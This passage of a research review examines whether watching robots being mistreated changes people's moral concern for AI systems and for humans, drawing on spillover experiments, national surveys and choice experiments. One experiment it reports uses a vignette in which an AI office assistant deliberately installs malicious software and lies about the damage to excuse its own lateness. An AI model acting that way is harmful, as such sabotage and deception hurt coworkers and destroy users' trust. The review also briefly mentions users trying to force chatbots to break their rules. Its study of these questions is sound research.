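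Policy has moved ahead of this evidence. The UN's child-rights committee advised in 2018 that children should neither watch nor take part in bullfights, because of their "harmful effects", according to The Irish Times' *Bullfights in Spain and Portugal should be child-free zones, say campaigners* (2024). Hardly any Spanish region has acted on the advice. People who want to restrict robot-abuse videos could make a similar precautionary case, but with even less evidence.

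### How far the analogy holds

The media research is most useful for assessing the claim that watching robot abuse makes people crueller to other people, which is an audience version of the Kantian argument. If weeks of killing realistic human characters in video games has at most a small effect on how men respond to another man's pain, a few short clips of people kicking machines probably don't do much either. Players commit the violence themselves while viewers only watch it, but according to most theories that difference should make the games more harmful. The main reservation is that the randomised experiments lasting weeks did not include children.

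The same research is much less informative about views of robots' moral status. The researchers measured aggression and empathy towards people, and did not ask whether players had come to believe that people matter less. They had little reason to ask, since hardly anyone doubts that people have moral status. But what robots are owed is an open question, so an experiment that measured only viewers' feelings would miss any change in their beliefs about it, which is the change of most interest.

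Views about people are also harder to change, because law, upbringing and daily contact support the belief that other humans matter. Most people have had little reason to decide what they think about robots. In Küster and colleagues' study, viewers' hopes for AI differed depending on which robot they had just seen for a couple of minutes. Robot-abuse clips might therefore change attitudes to machines more than violent games change attitudes to people, but attitudes to machines might also change back just as easily.

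A player who feels uneasy can think "it's only a game", which is true and doesn't apply to anyone outside the game. A viewer who feels sorry for Spot can think "it's only a machine", which applies to every other robot and AI system, including any that might one day be able to feel. Repeating that thought could build a general belief in a way that dismissing a fictional death does not. No well-studied form of violent entertainment offers a close comparison, because none has a real victim whose capacity to feel is in doubt. Bullfights have a real victim, but few people doubt that a bull can feel pain.

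Desensitisation can also only weaken an existing reaction. Participants in the shock experiment reacted strongly to the actor's pain, but many people react only mildly to an abused robot, which leaves less room for the reaction to weaken. Media researchers were looking for a loss of empathy, whereas research on the harm-made mind gives a reason to expect that abuse could also raise a robot's moral standing. A long-term study of robot abuse would have to look for changes in both directions, and check whether different viewers change in opposite ways.

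Lengersdorff and colleagues' design would suit such a study. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a few clips a week for two months, showing people mistreating robots or the same robots working undisturbed, and ask them at least a month later what robots can feel and what people owe them. A third group could see the mistreatment without its laughter or cheerful commentary, as some of the children in Madrid did. The researchers would need about 610 people in each group at the final questionnaire to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.16, equivalent to Prescott and colleagues' 0.08. They would need more people at the start to allow for dropouts.

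## Whether reactions to one machine carry over to others and to people

Even if years of robot-abuse clips changed what people think of Spot or Atlas, this would matter for future AI systems only if the change spread to other machines, including ones without bodies. Psychologists use the term "moral spillover" for the transfer of a moral attitude or behaviour from one being or setting to another. In *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, Manoli and Pauketat (2023) review research on moral spillover for the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people extend moral concern to new groups. They distinguish transfer between beings or settings from transfer over time, as when people who start buying eco-friendly products buy them more often a year later. Robot clips would have to produce both kinds of transfer to affect views of future AI systems, because those systems are different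 machines and don't exist yet.

### One assistant's bad act

The best evidence on spillover between AI systems comes from two preregistered experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025). In one, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. Half read that the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which got coworkers into trouble. The others read that it downloaded ordinary software. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how likely the assistant and its whole group (chatbot assistants or human personal assistants) were to do wrong, and how much moral concern they deserved, with items such as whether they "deserve to be treated with respect".

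In the other experiment, 684 people read the same story about an assistant called Ezal, a name that sounded neither clearly human nor clearly artificial in a pilot test. This time they rated AIs in general and humans in general.

| Group rated | Likely to do wrong, after ordinary act | Likely to do wrong, after bad act | Deserves concern, after ordinary act | Deserves concern, after bad act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
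| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 5.89 | 5.53 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 6.59 | 6.34 |

One assistant's bad behavior lowered moral concern for chatbot assistants and for human assistants by about the same amount. When the groups were all AIs and all humans, concern fell by 0.63 points for AIs and by 0.25 for humans, and the drop for humans was not statistically significant. The researchers call this a double standard and suggest, without testing it, that people see AIs as much alike, as they tend to see any group they don't belong to. They cite 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 people, which found that an AI's mistake in a welfare decision counted against other AIs more than a human's mistake counted against other humans.

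The double standard is clearer for expected wrongdoing than for moral concern. Ezal's sabotage made people expect much more wrongdoing from AIs when Ezal was an AI, but hardly any more from humans when Ezal was human. Moral concern for humans started near the top of the scale, where ratings vary little. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors puts the fall in concern at about 0.4 standard deviations for both AIs and humans. People may therefore have generalised from the human Ezal too, but had less room on the scale to show it.

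In the Ezal experiment, concern for the AI Ezal itself fell by 1.25 points, so about half of that change carried over to AIs in general. The chatbot experiment can't provide a second estimate because three of the four averages printed for the individual assistants are identical to those for the groups, which looks like a copying error. The analyses excluded about a sixth of recruits in the chatbot experiment and a fifth in the Ezal one, mostly for misidentifying the assistant as human or AI, so the remaining readers may have been unusually attentive.

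In these experiments the AI does something wrong, whereas in staged mistreatment it is the victim. A chatbot that sabotages an office gives people a reason to be wary of similar chatbots. Watching someone kick a robot gives them no such reason, so pity for the robot might spread to other machines less easily than distrust does, or not at all. The findings apply more directly to shows in which the machine misbehaves, such as Rizzbot's obscene gesture or the parody in which a computer-generated Atlas turns on the people mistreating it. Viewers who think the machine acted wrongly might become less concerned about how other AIs are treated, even those that did nothing.

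### Machines that make people seem less human

Attitudes to machines might also affect the treatment of people. Kant's argument about character predicts this because cruelty hardens whoever practises it. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, propose a route that involves no cruelty. When a machine seems to have feelings, people start to think of machines and humans as more alike. The machine still ranks lower, so the comparison pulls their view of humans down. Kim and McGill tested this in five preregistered experiments:

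| People | What they saw or read about | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Atlas dancing or doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions, from 1 to 7 | 3.04 after dancing, 2.64 after parkour (d = 0.38) |
| 451 | The same clips, with Atlas described as having ordinary or superhuman senses | Denying human qualities to people, from 1 to 7 | Ordinary: 3.32 against 2.99 (d = 0.32). Superhuman: 2.83 against 3.16 (d = −0.37) |
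| 651 | An AI therapist, a diagnostic AI or a program that summarises surveys | Denying human qualities to people | 3.12, 2.92 and 2.86 (d of about 0.2 for the therapist against either) |
| 280 | An article about AI's emotional abilities or about their limits | Choosing an Amazon gift card over a Costco one after reading about harsh conditions at Amazon | 65% against 52% |
| 331 | A virtual assistant that responds to customers' emotions or one that summarises their details | Giving a 25-cent bonus to a mental-health fund for customer-service staff | 37% against 50% |

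The harsh conditions included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing workers in tiny capsule rooms. The last two experiments are the most informative because participants' choices affected a possible prize or a real payment. Both differences are equivalent to a d of about 0.3. In the 651-person experiment, people who read about the diagnostic AI viewed humans no differently, even though it seemed more capable than the survey program. This suggests that the effect came from an AI's apparent emotional ability rather than its apparent intelligence.

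In the 451-person experiment, the effect reversed among participants who read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. In that group, those who watched it dance credited people with more humanity than those who watched it do parkour. Kim and McGill had predicted this, reasoning that a machine too unlike humans makes humans seem warmer by contrast. In a separate test with 308 people, the superhuman senses made no difference to how much mind people saw in Atlas. Similar perceptions of a robot's mind can therefore lower or raise regard for humans, depending on what else people believe about the robot. The effect on a real audience is hard to predict because its members know different things about Atlas.

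In *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, published by her university, LSE, Hye-young Kim warns that people may start treating humans "more like machines". The experiments support that possibility, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Several key results only just reached significance, including those for the gift card (p = 0.036) and the donation (p = 0.016), and such results tend to overstate an effect. The gift card is also an ambiguous measure, because an enthusiastic article about AI might make a technology company more attractive without making its workers seem less human.

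None of these experiments involved abuse of a robot or assistant. If abuse led viewers to see more mind in a robot, Kim and McGill's theory would predict slightly lower regard for people. But the larger George experiment found almost no overall change in perceived mind after harm, whereas watching Atlas dance raised it by about half a standard deviation. Watching abuse would therefore be unlikely to lower regard for people in this way, unless the rise in perceived pain alone was enough.

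### Children with dogs, and other friendly contact

Concern for an animal can apparently carry over to a machine that resembles it. A 2016 study by Nadia Chernyak and Heather Gary found that five- and seven-year-olds who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than children without one, according to Manoli and Pauketat. The researchers could not assign children to grow up with dogs, so other differences between families may explain the result. Children who have dogs may also simply know to pat a dog rather than poke it.

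A robot dog is also an easy case for transfer because, unlike a chatbot, it is built to resemble an animal that children already know. Its movement, which a chatbot also lacks, may matter as well. An earlier conference paper, *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior* (Chernyak and Gary, 2014), linked children's moral regard for a robot dog to its moving by itself.

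Manoli and Pauketat describe several other cases in which the effects of friendly contact with a robot carried over to people or other robots. People gave more to charities for humans after a robot hugged them, and people who had dealt with a helpful robot shared more with others. Pleasant contact with one robot often improved attitudes to robots in general. But in a 2016 study, people who already disliked robots had an even lower opinion of robots in general after contact with one. Clips of abuse might likewise widen the gap between sympathetic and hostile viewers.

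### Different bodies and different minds

Most of the robots in the videos can stagger or fall, which a language model can't do. In *This robot stinks!* (2017), 80 participants watched someone mistreat either a humanoid robot or a computer. They sympathised with the robot but not necessarily with the computer. A possible reason, given in Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, is that people react strongly to physical movement and will treat even a randomly moving stick as if it were alive.

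A humanlike body may not be necessary, though. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, asked parents to judge a child's aggression toward a smart speaker, a robot or a tablet. They saw the most mistreatment with the speaker and the least with the tablet, and only that difference was statistically significant. A voice may therefore be enough to make an attack on a device look like mistreatment. Parents could also have been thinking about the child's manners, which would make the type of device less important.

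People already mistreat AI systems that have no body. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023 with 25 chatbots on a site where people test and compare models. After correcting for detection errors, they estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9% of their messages. Their definition of mistreatment included insults, threats and attempts to force the assistant to break its rules.

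Zeng and colleagues found that hostility in users' opening messages varied much more from one chatbot to another than hostility after the chatbot had replied. Many users therefore seem to have arrived hostile. They might have carried this over from earlier dealings with machines, or they might have picked models with few restrictions to provoke. The researchers did not follow the same people from one chatbot to another, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

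Concern may also fail to carry over to machines that don't seem to have minds. Viewers pitied Pleo, the toy dinosaur, partly because it cried and choked, and their concern may extend only to machines that do something similar. Manoli and Pauketat point out that an AI system that can feel, but has no body or an unfamiliar one, might receive none of the concern people give to a robot dog. If so, staged mistreatment would increase concern for the machines that best imitate suffering, whether or not they can suffer.

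### Excuses and principles

How viewers explain a clip to themselves may matter as much as how the robot looks. Someone who sees the kick to Spot as just a test has little reason to change their view of Spot, let alone of chatbots. But that explanation applies only to that kick, while "it's only a machine" applies to every AI system. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by showing the same clip with a caption about testing, a caption saying that machines have no feelings, or no caption.

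Concern based on a principle could spread further than pity for one robot. Some of Yang and colleagues' viewers were angry about how people treat "things that cannot fight back", a description that fits chatbots as well as humanoid robots. Research on environmental habits, which Manoli and Pauketat use as a guide, suggests that one good habit is more likely to lead to others when the habits are similar and when people see themselves as caring about the cause. Viewers who condemn robot abuse because they see themselves as opposed to bullying might therefore extend that view to other AI systems.

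Even if a reaction to one machine carries over to others or to people, it might not change what people do. A meta-analysis of environmental research found that adopting one green behaviour makes people intend to adopt others but doesn't necessarily lead them to do so. Manoli and Pauketat note that most work on human–AI interaction has also measured intentions.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to mistreat a machine, or to watch someone else do so, and then measured how they treated a person, an animal or a different AI system. Each existing study lacks part of this test, which would be the most direct way to find out whether staged mistreatment has wider effects. Küster and colleagues asked about hopes and fears for AI after robot clips, but combined viewers of abuse with viewers of harmless demonstrations. Gong measured how people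 intended to behave toward service robots. *How do people react when seeing a robot being mistreated?* (2025), a news article about Gong's work, warns that customers may extend their rudeness to human staff, but the experiments did not test this.

Research with human victims hasn't answered whether these reactions carry over to others either. *The social dimension of service interactions* reports five studies in which people who saw a customer be rude to an employee felt warmer toward that employee and offered emotional support. They were less likely to do so if the employee had been rude back or seemed to be at fault. This warmth was toward the mistreated employee, so the finding doesn't show that watching rudeness makes people kinder to anyone else.

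Researchers could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning people to see a robot being attacked or left undisturbed, then giving them a chance to help or harm a different robot, a text-only assistant or a stranger. The choice could require people to give something up, as Kim and McGill's donation did. If people treated the other robot differently but not the assistant, that would suggest that reactions carry over only to machines with bodies. A change only toward the stranger would support the worry that watching mistreatment affects people's character, but it would not show that they viewed machines' moral status differently.

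Such an experiment would need to be large. In the larger George experiment, harm raised perceived pain by about d = 0.29. If half of that effect carried over to other AI systems, as in the Ezal experiment, the effect on them would be about 0.15, and researchers would need roughly 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Half may be optimistic, because it assumes that sympathy for a victim spreads as readily as distrust of a culprit.

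## Surveys and choice experiments on concern for AI systems

Many people already have opinions about how others should treat AI systems, and watching mistreatment may change those opinions. The Sentience Institute has tracked them in the United States since 2021 with its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Other researchers have run experiments on what raises concern for AI, and a few have tested whether people act on that concern.

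### What Americans say about sentient AI

In each wave of AIMS, researchers question a new sample of about 1,100 to 1,200 adults that matches the US population on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They define "robots/AIs" to include computer programs without a body, and "sentient" robots/AIs as those that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

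*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the survey's first wave, from late 2021. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle. About a quarter agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 37% supported legal rights for sentient AIs in the same wave.

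The percentages for respect and the moral circle exclude people who chose "No opinion", about 17% of respondents on the average question about how to treat sentient AIs. If the same share had no opinion on these two questions, about 62% of all respondents agreed about respect and about 40% agreed about the moral circle.

The wording also limits what the answers can show, because the statements are about AIs defined as able to suffer. Someone who thinks no machine will ever feel anything can still agree that torturing a sentient one is wrong, so such answers don't show how people think others should treat Spot or an existing chatbot. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence bias. Pauketat and colleagues are somewhat reassured that most respondents also agreed with less kindly statements, such as that AIs should be subservient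 to humans. But people who agree with everything would also give those answers.

Opposition to cruelty toward AI seems more widespread than support for AI rights in general. Anthis and colleagues describe a study by Lima and colleagues, who presented 11 possible rights for AI to about 1,400 people. Participants tended to reject most of them, including free speech and the right to enter contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment. But few AIMS respondents were willing to join a public demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs.

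### Later waves

The institute repeated the survey with 1,169 people in April and May 2023. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that only nine of 93 comparisons with 2021 were statistically significant. People felt more threatened by AI than in 2021, attributed more mind to existing systems (especially analytical thinking) and had seen more stories and news about AI. They also thought sentient AI was more likely within a century and felt more moral concern for animal-like companion robots.

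Anthis and colleagues, using the same two waves, report that moral concern for AI increased significantly. The increase was in an index of concern for 11 kinds of AI, from factory robots to digital copies of human brains. But support for welfare standards and agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect both fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a survey wave of 1,099 people from November and December 2024. Of these, 17% believed that sentient AI already exists, 45% didn't and 38% weren't sure. About one in five believed it in 2023. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Anthis and colleagues give 69% for 2023, apparently from an extra survey with additional policy questions, so question wording may affect the results as much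 as a year or two of news.

People could support a ban to spare machines from suffering or to protect humans from machines, so support for a ban does not measure concern for AI. In the 2021 data, caution about developing sentient AI did not correlate with concern for how people treat it.

### Why the trend can't be credited to the videos

Some measures of concern rose between the 2021 and 2023 survey waves, a period when millions of people watched robots being kicked and insulted. Any of several other events in that period could have changed what people think about AI. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in March 2023 prominent researchers and executives called for a pause in advanced AI development.

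The dates of the videos don't fit the survey results well either. The best-known clips of Boston Dynamics' robot dogs, which might seem to explain the increased concern for animal-like robots, are from 2015 and 2018. Of the five videos described at the start, three appeared before the 2021 wave and two after the 2023 one. The "clanker" skits and the punch to Rizzbot came in 2025, after the 2024 wave. The institute ran another wave in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026). Comparing it with the 2024 wave would cover the months when the skits spread, but also a year of other news about AI.

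Fewer people have seen such clips than the view counts suggest. In the 2024 wave, 13% of respondents said they had witnessed robot abuse in a gif or other visual media, and 4% said they had witnessed it directly. The true share may be higher, because someone who took the film of Atlas and the hockey stick for an engineering test wouldn't report it as abuse. Part of the gap between the view counts and the survey figures exists because the views come from all over the world.

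In the larger George experiment, harm raised perceived pain by about 0.29 standard deviations. Suppose a clip raised concern for AI by that much in everyone who saw it, the effect never faded, and all 13% saw their first clip between two survey waves. Average concern in the population would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 11,000 people in each wave for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. With about 1,200 per wave, they can reliably detect only changes of about 0.11 standard deviations or more.

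AIMS can't track changes in individual people's views, because the researchers exclude anyone who took part in an earlier wave. They could compare respondents who have seen clips of robot abuse with those who haven't, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. In the 2021 survey, people who encountered more stories and information about AI tended to show more concern for it, but owning a robotic or AI device was not associated with concern. Pauketat and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from this. People who already care about AI may read more about it.

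### Where the participants come from

The same comparison across samples shows the opposite pattern. In late 2024 the institute also gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, the recruitment platform that Yang and colleagues used for their study of anger about mistreated robots. Of these participants, 22% had seen robot abuse in visual media and 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 13% and 29% in the nationally representative sample. Yet the Prolific participants expressed less moral concern for AI. If exposure explained concern, they should have expressed more.

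The gap in concern was 0.43 points, or about 0.45 standard deviations by a rough calculation from the published standard error. That is larger than the effect of harm on perceived pain in the George experiments. Differences in age, politics, exposure to AI and other measured characteristics explained only about 4% of the gap, so adjusting a Prolific sample for them wouldn't make it representative.

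An unrepresentative sample matters less for experiments than for polls. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison between groups of Prolific users, but average concern in either group may be lower than in the country as a whole. Other Americans may also respond more or less strongly to the same story or clip.

### Which AIs people would least like to harm

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, tested which features of an AI raise the most concern. They ran a conjoint experiment, a method from market research for separating the effects of many features at once. They recruited 1,163 Americans through Prolific, showed each of them 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings, and asked which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm.

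The researchers described each being by seven features, such as how far it cooperates with humans. They drew the seven at random from a list of 11 for each participant, then set the level of each feature at random for each being. A cooperative AI was therefore as likely as an uncooperative one to have a human-like body or express emotions, for example. These other differences balance out across 30,238 descriptions, so if participants choose cooperative AIs more often, cooperation must be the reason.

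The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that participants would choose an AI as the one it is more wrong to harm. Unless stated otherwise, each figure compares an AI that has the feature "to a great extent" with one that doesn't have it at all.

| Feature | Points added |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
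| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, against no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts without human control | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program | 9.1 |
| Great intelligence, against some | 8.4 |
| Robot-like body, against no body | 6.6 |

An AI that existed for companionship also gained 8 to 12 points over one that existed for business, entertainment or experiments.

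The ranking suggests that some mistreated machines will get more concern than others. Spot and Atlas have robot-like bodies and struggle to stay upright, which resembles avoiding damage, and both features have fairly weak effects. Pleo cries when someone chokes it, and expressing emotions has one of the strongest effects. Having a body also seems to matter less than the videos might suggest. If the effects add up, an AI with no body that strongly expresses emotions would be chosen about six points more often than one with a human-like body that expresses none.

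Moral judgment's top ranking is surprising because the 2007 mind survey and the theory of moral typecasting both tie concern more to a being's capacity to feel than to its capacity for moral action. Ladak and colleagues suggest that AI is a special case because people see it as a threat and grant it concern only if it shows good intentions towards them. This would help explain why people disapproved of the robot that fought back in Corridor Digital's clips. But the experiment doesn't show that perceived threat is the reason. Participants may also have taken moral judgment as a sign of a richer mind.

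Participants had to choose one AI from every pair, even if they thought it was never wrong to harm a machine. The results therefore rank AIs against one another but don't show how much anyone cares about them. The choices were also hypothetical, and "harm" could mean kicking a robot or deleting a program. When the researchers asked 20 more people how they had understood the word, most took it to include both physical and psychological damage.

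### Telling people that an AI can feel

In the conjoint experiment, the researchers described what AIs do and left participants to decide whether the AIs had feelings. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) instead told participants whether an AI was sentient. Across four preregistered experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and searches for information. Some read that Corion was sentient and had felt "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze entered the room, while others read that it felt nothing. The researchers also varied whether Corion was autonomous, meaning that it could turn itself on and choose its own goals.

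Participants then rated how much mind Corion had. They also rated statements about AIs in general, such as that robots and AIs deserve respect (treatment) and that fairness considerations apply to them (fairness). The table gives the effects in standard deviations (d). Those for the largest experiment are approximate conversions from its published statistics.

| Experiment | What Corion had | Corion's mind | Treatment of AIs | Fairness to AIs |
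|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 people | Autonomy | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 256 people | Sentience | 2.14 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1,451 people | Autonomy | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 1,451 people | Sentience | 1.97 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Sentience had a very large effect on how much mind people saw in Corion, but only a small effect on their concern for AIs. One reason is that people rated the mind of one AI but the treatment of all AIs, so the smaller effect also depends on how far a belief about one machine carries over to the rest. Concern for Corion itself may have risen much more.

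Autonomy raised concern for AI about as much as sentience did, although it increased perceived mind far less. This may be partly because one of the statements about how to treat AIs is that damaging them "without their consent" is wrong, which makes more sense if an AI can make its own choices. Autonomy also made people see AI as more harmful, while sentience did so in only one of three experiments. In the two experiments that combined them, people showed no more concern for an AI with both capacities than for one that was only sentient.

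These results suggest roughly how much concern a clip could produce by changing how people see a robot's mind. Concern for AIs in general rose by 0.1 to 0.3 for each standard deviation increase in perceived mind. If the rise of 0.29 in perceived pain from the George experiment counted in full as an increase in perceived mind, it would raise that concern by only about 0.03 to 0.1 standard deviations, assuming the relationship is the same for small and large changes. Clips may also affect concern in other ways. For example, viewers who saw Atlas abused wanted to protect it but did not think it more conscious.

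In every version participants read, Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home, so the experiments don't test the effect of mistreatment. Adding a version in which the boss treats Corion fairly would be a simple test of whether mistreatment raises concern more when people already think the victim can feel.

### A chatbot that argues for digital people

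Arguments can change opinions more than these descriptions did. In an online experiment, researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine digital humans, exact computer simulations of people with the same capacity to suffer. Participants rated how bad it would be to harm one, from 0 (not at all bad) to 100 (as bad as harming a typical human). They then exchanged four rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which tried to persuade half of them that harming a digital human is as wrong as harming a biological one, and the other half that harming a chimpanzee is as wrong as harming a human.

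The average rating for harming a digital human rose from 44 to 57 among people who discussed digital humans, an effect of d = 0.59 compared with those who discussed chimpanzees. Their belief that digital humans could suffer rose from 54 to 64. The researchers had told everyone that digital humans would suffer exactly as biological humans do, but given the starting figure of 54, many people evidently didn't accept the premise. Some AIMS respondents may likewise have answered questions about "sentient" AIs while picturing machines that only seem to feel.

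Mind and concern were much more closely linked here than in the Corion experiments. Across both kinds of being, each extra point for suffering went with about 0.65 more points for the wrongness of harm, compared with about 0.12 for each extra point for intelligence. One likely reason is that people rated the suffering of a being and the wrongness of harming that same being, whereas the Corion participants rated one AI's mind and their concern for all AIs. People may also have adjusted one answer to match the other.

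The measured change in ratings is probably larger than the real change in participants' views. After the conversation, the researchers showed participants their earlier answers and invited them to revise any view that had changed. After four rounds with a chatbot that argued for one side, participants could easily guess which way to move their ratings. Comparing them with the chimpanzee group doesn't remove this problem, because the chatbot had urged that group to change a different answer. The researchers planned to question the same people again about a month later to see whether the change lasted.

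Even if half the change was politeness, the other half would still be as large as the effect of harm in the George experiment. Opinions that shift this much in a few minutes are probably not firmly held, so videos of abuse could move them too. An argument, film or news story could also move them, in either direction.

### Condemning abuse and belittling the robot anyway

All these studies measured what people say. Another group of researchers ran two experiments to test whether beliefs about a robot's mind affect behaviour. In one, conducted online, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off against its wishes. People told that the robot could think and feel condemned the treatment slightly more than people told that it couldn't (3.27 against 2.96, partial eta squared = 0.024).

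In the other study, 67 people spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized robot that chirps, explores the table and reacts badly when someone shakes it. Half had read that Vector could think and feel, and half that it couldn't. Those who had read that it could again condemned mistreatment more, averaging 3.98 against 3.57 on a five-point scale, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.51).

Participants also chose one of four reviews to go on public display next to Vector at the laboratory's open day. All four were positive and about equally informative, but two were condescending towards the robot. Reading that Vector had a mind had no detectable effect on whether participants picked a condescending review. Those who picked one condemned mistreatment of Vector more than those who didn't.

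This seems to show that people can believe a robot has a mind, disapprove of abusing it and still humiliate it, as the children did in the Osaka mall. But with 67 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups, such as 33% of one group and 67% of the other choosing a condescending review.

The review is also a weak substitute for abuse. A mildly patronising review of a small, cute robot might come from affection, which would explain why the people who chose one were also the most protective. Participants answered the questions about mistreatment after choosing, so some may have been making up for a choice they felt bad about. The researchers call the measure subtle and say they can't be sure anyone meant to humiliate Vector.

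### Money for making a chatbot suffer

*Moral Concern for AI* describes a more direct test, the AI Harm Game, in which 498 Americans played three rounds with GPT-4o. In each round they could harm the chatbot for a small cash bonus. If they did, it vividly imitated suffering, and if they refrained, it thanked them. Participants were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, but on average they harmed the chatbot in only 1.4 of the three rounds (47%).

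Women and older people were more reluctant to harm the chatbot, and people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing. These links suggest that the choice partly reflected how people treat others, not just how much they wanted the money. People can hold back from harming a machine that has no body, but this doesn't mean they think they owe it anything. Some may have wanted to avoid an unpleasant message, enjoyed the thanks, or disliked appearing cruel to researchers who could see their choices. The bonus was small, so sparing the chatbot cost little. Raising the bonus step by step would show how much money people would give up to do so.

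An average of 1.4 could also come from very different patterns. Nearly everyone might have harmed the chatbot once or twice, or just under half might have harmed it every time while the rest never did. In the second case, the game would show a public that was more divided than hesitant.

Participants became less willing to harm the chatbot in later rounds, whereas desensitisation would have made them more willing. This is one of the few findings on repeated harm to a machine, and it is some evidence that people don't become desensitised within minutes. But the decline may have other causes. Some participants may have harmed the chatbot at first to see what it would do, as the children in Osaka did with the robot, and then lost their curiosity. Others may have felt that one bonus was enough.

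The game had only three rounds in one sitting, so it can't show how people respond after months of watching videos. Players also caused the harm themselves, whereas viewers of a stream only watch it. A viewer who gets used to seeing robots beaten might still refuse to hurt one, or might find it easier. A fall in the average also wouldn't rule out that a minority of players became more willing to cause harm as the game went on.

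Researchers could run the experiment missing from the work on moral spillover by having people play the game a few days after watching the robot clips. Participants would make a choice with real money at stake, involving an AI that has no body and isn't in the clips. A sample of 498 would probably be too small to detect the modest effect that might carry over from a robot to other AI systems.
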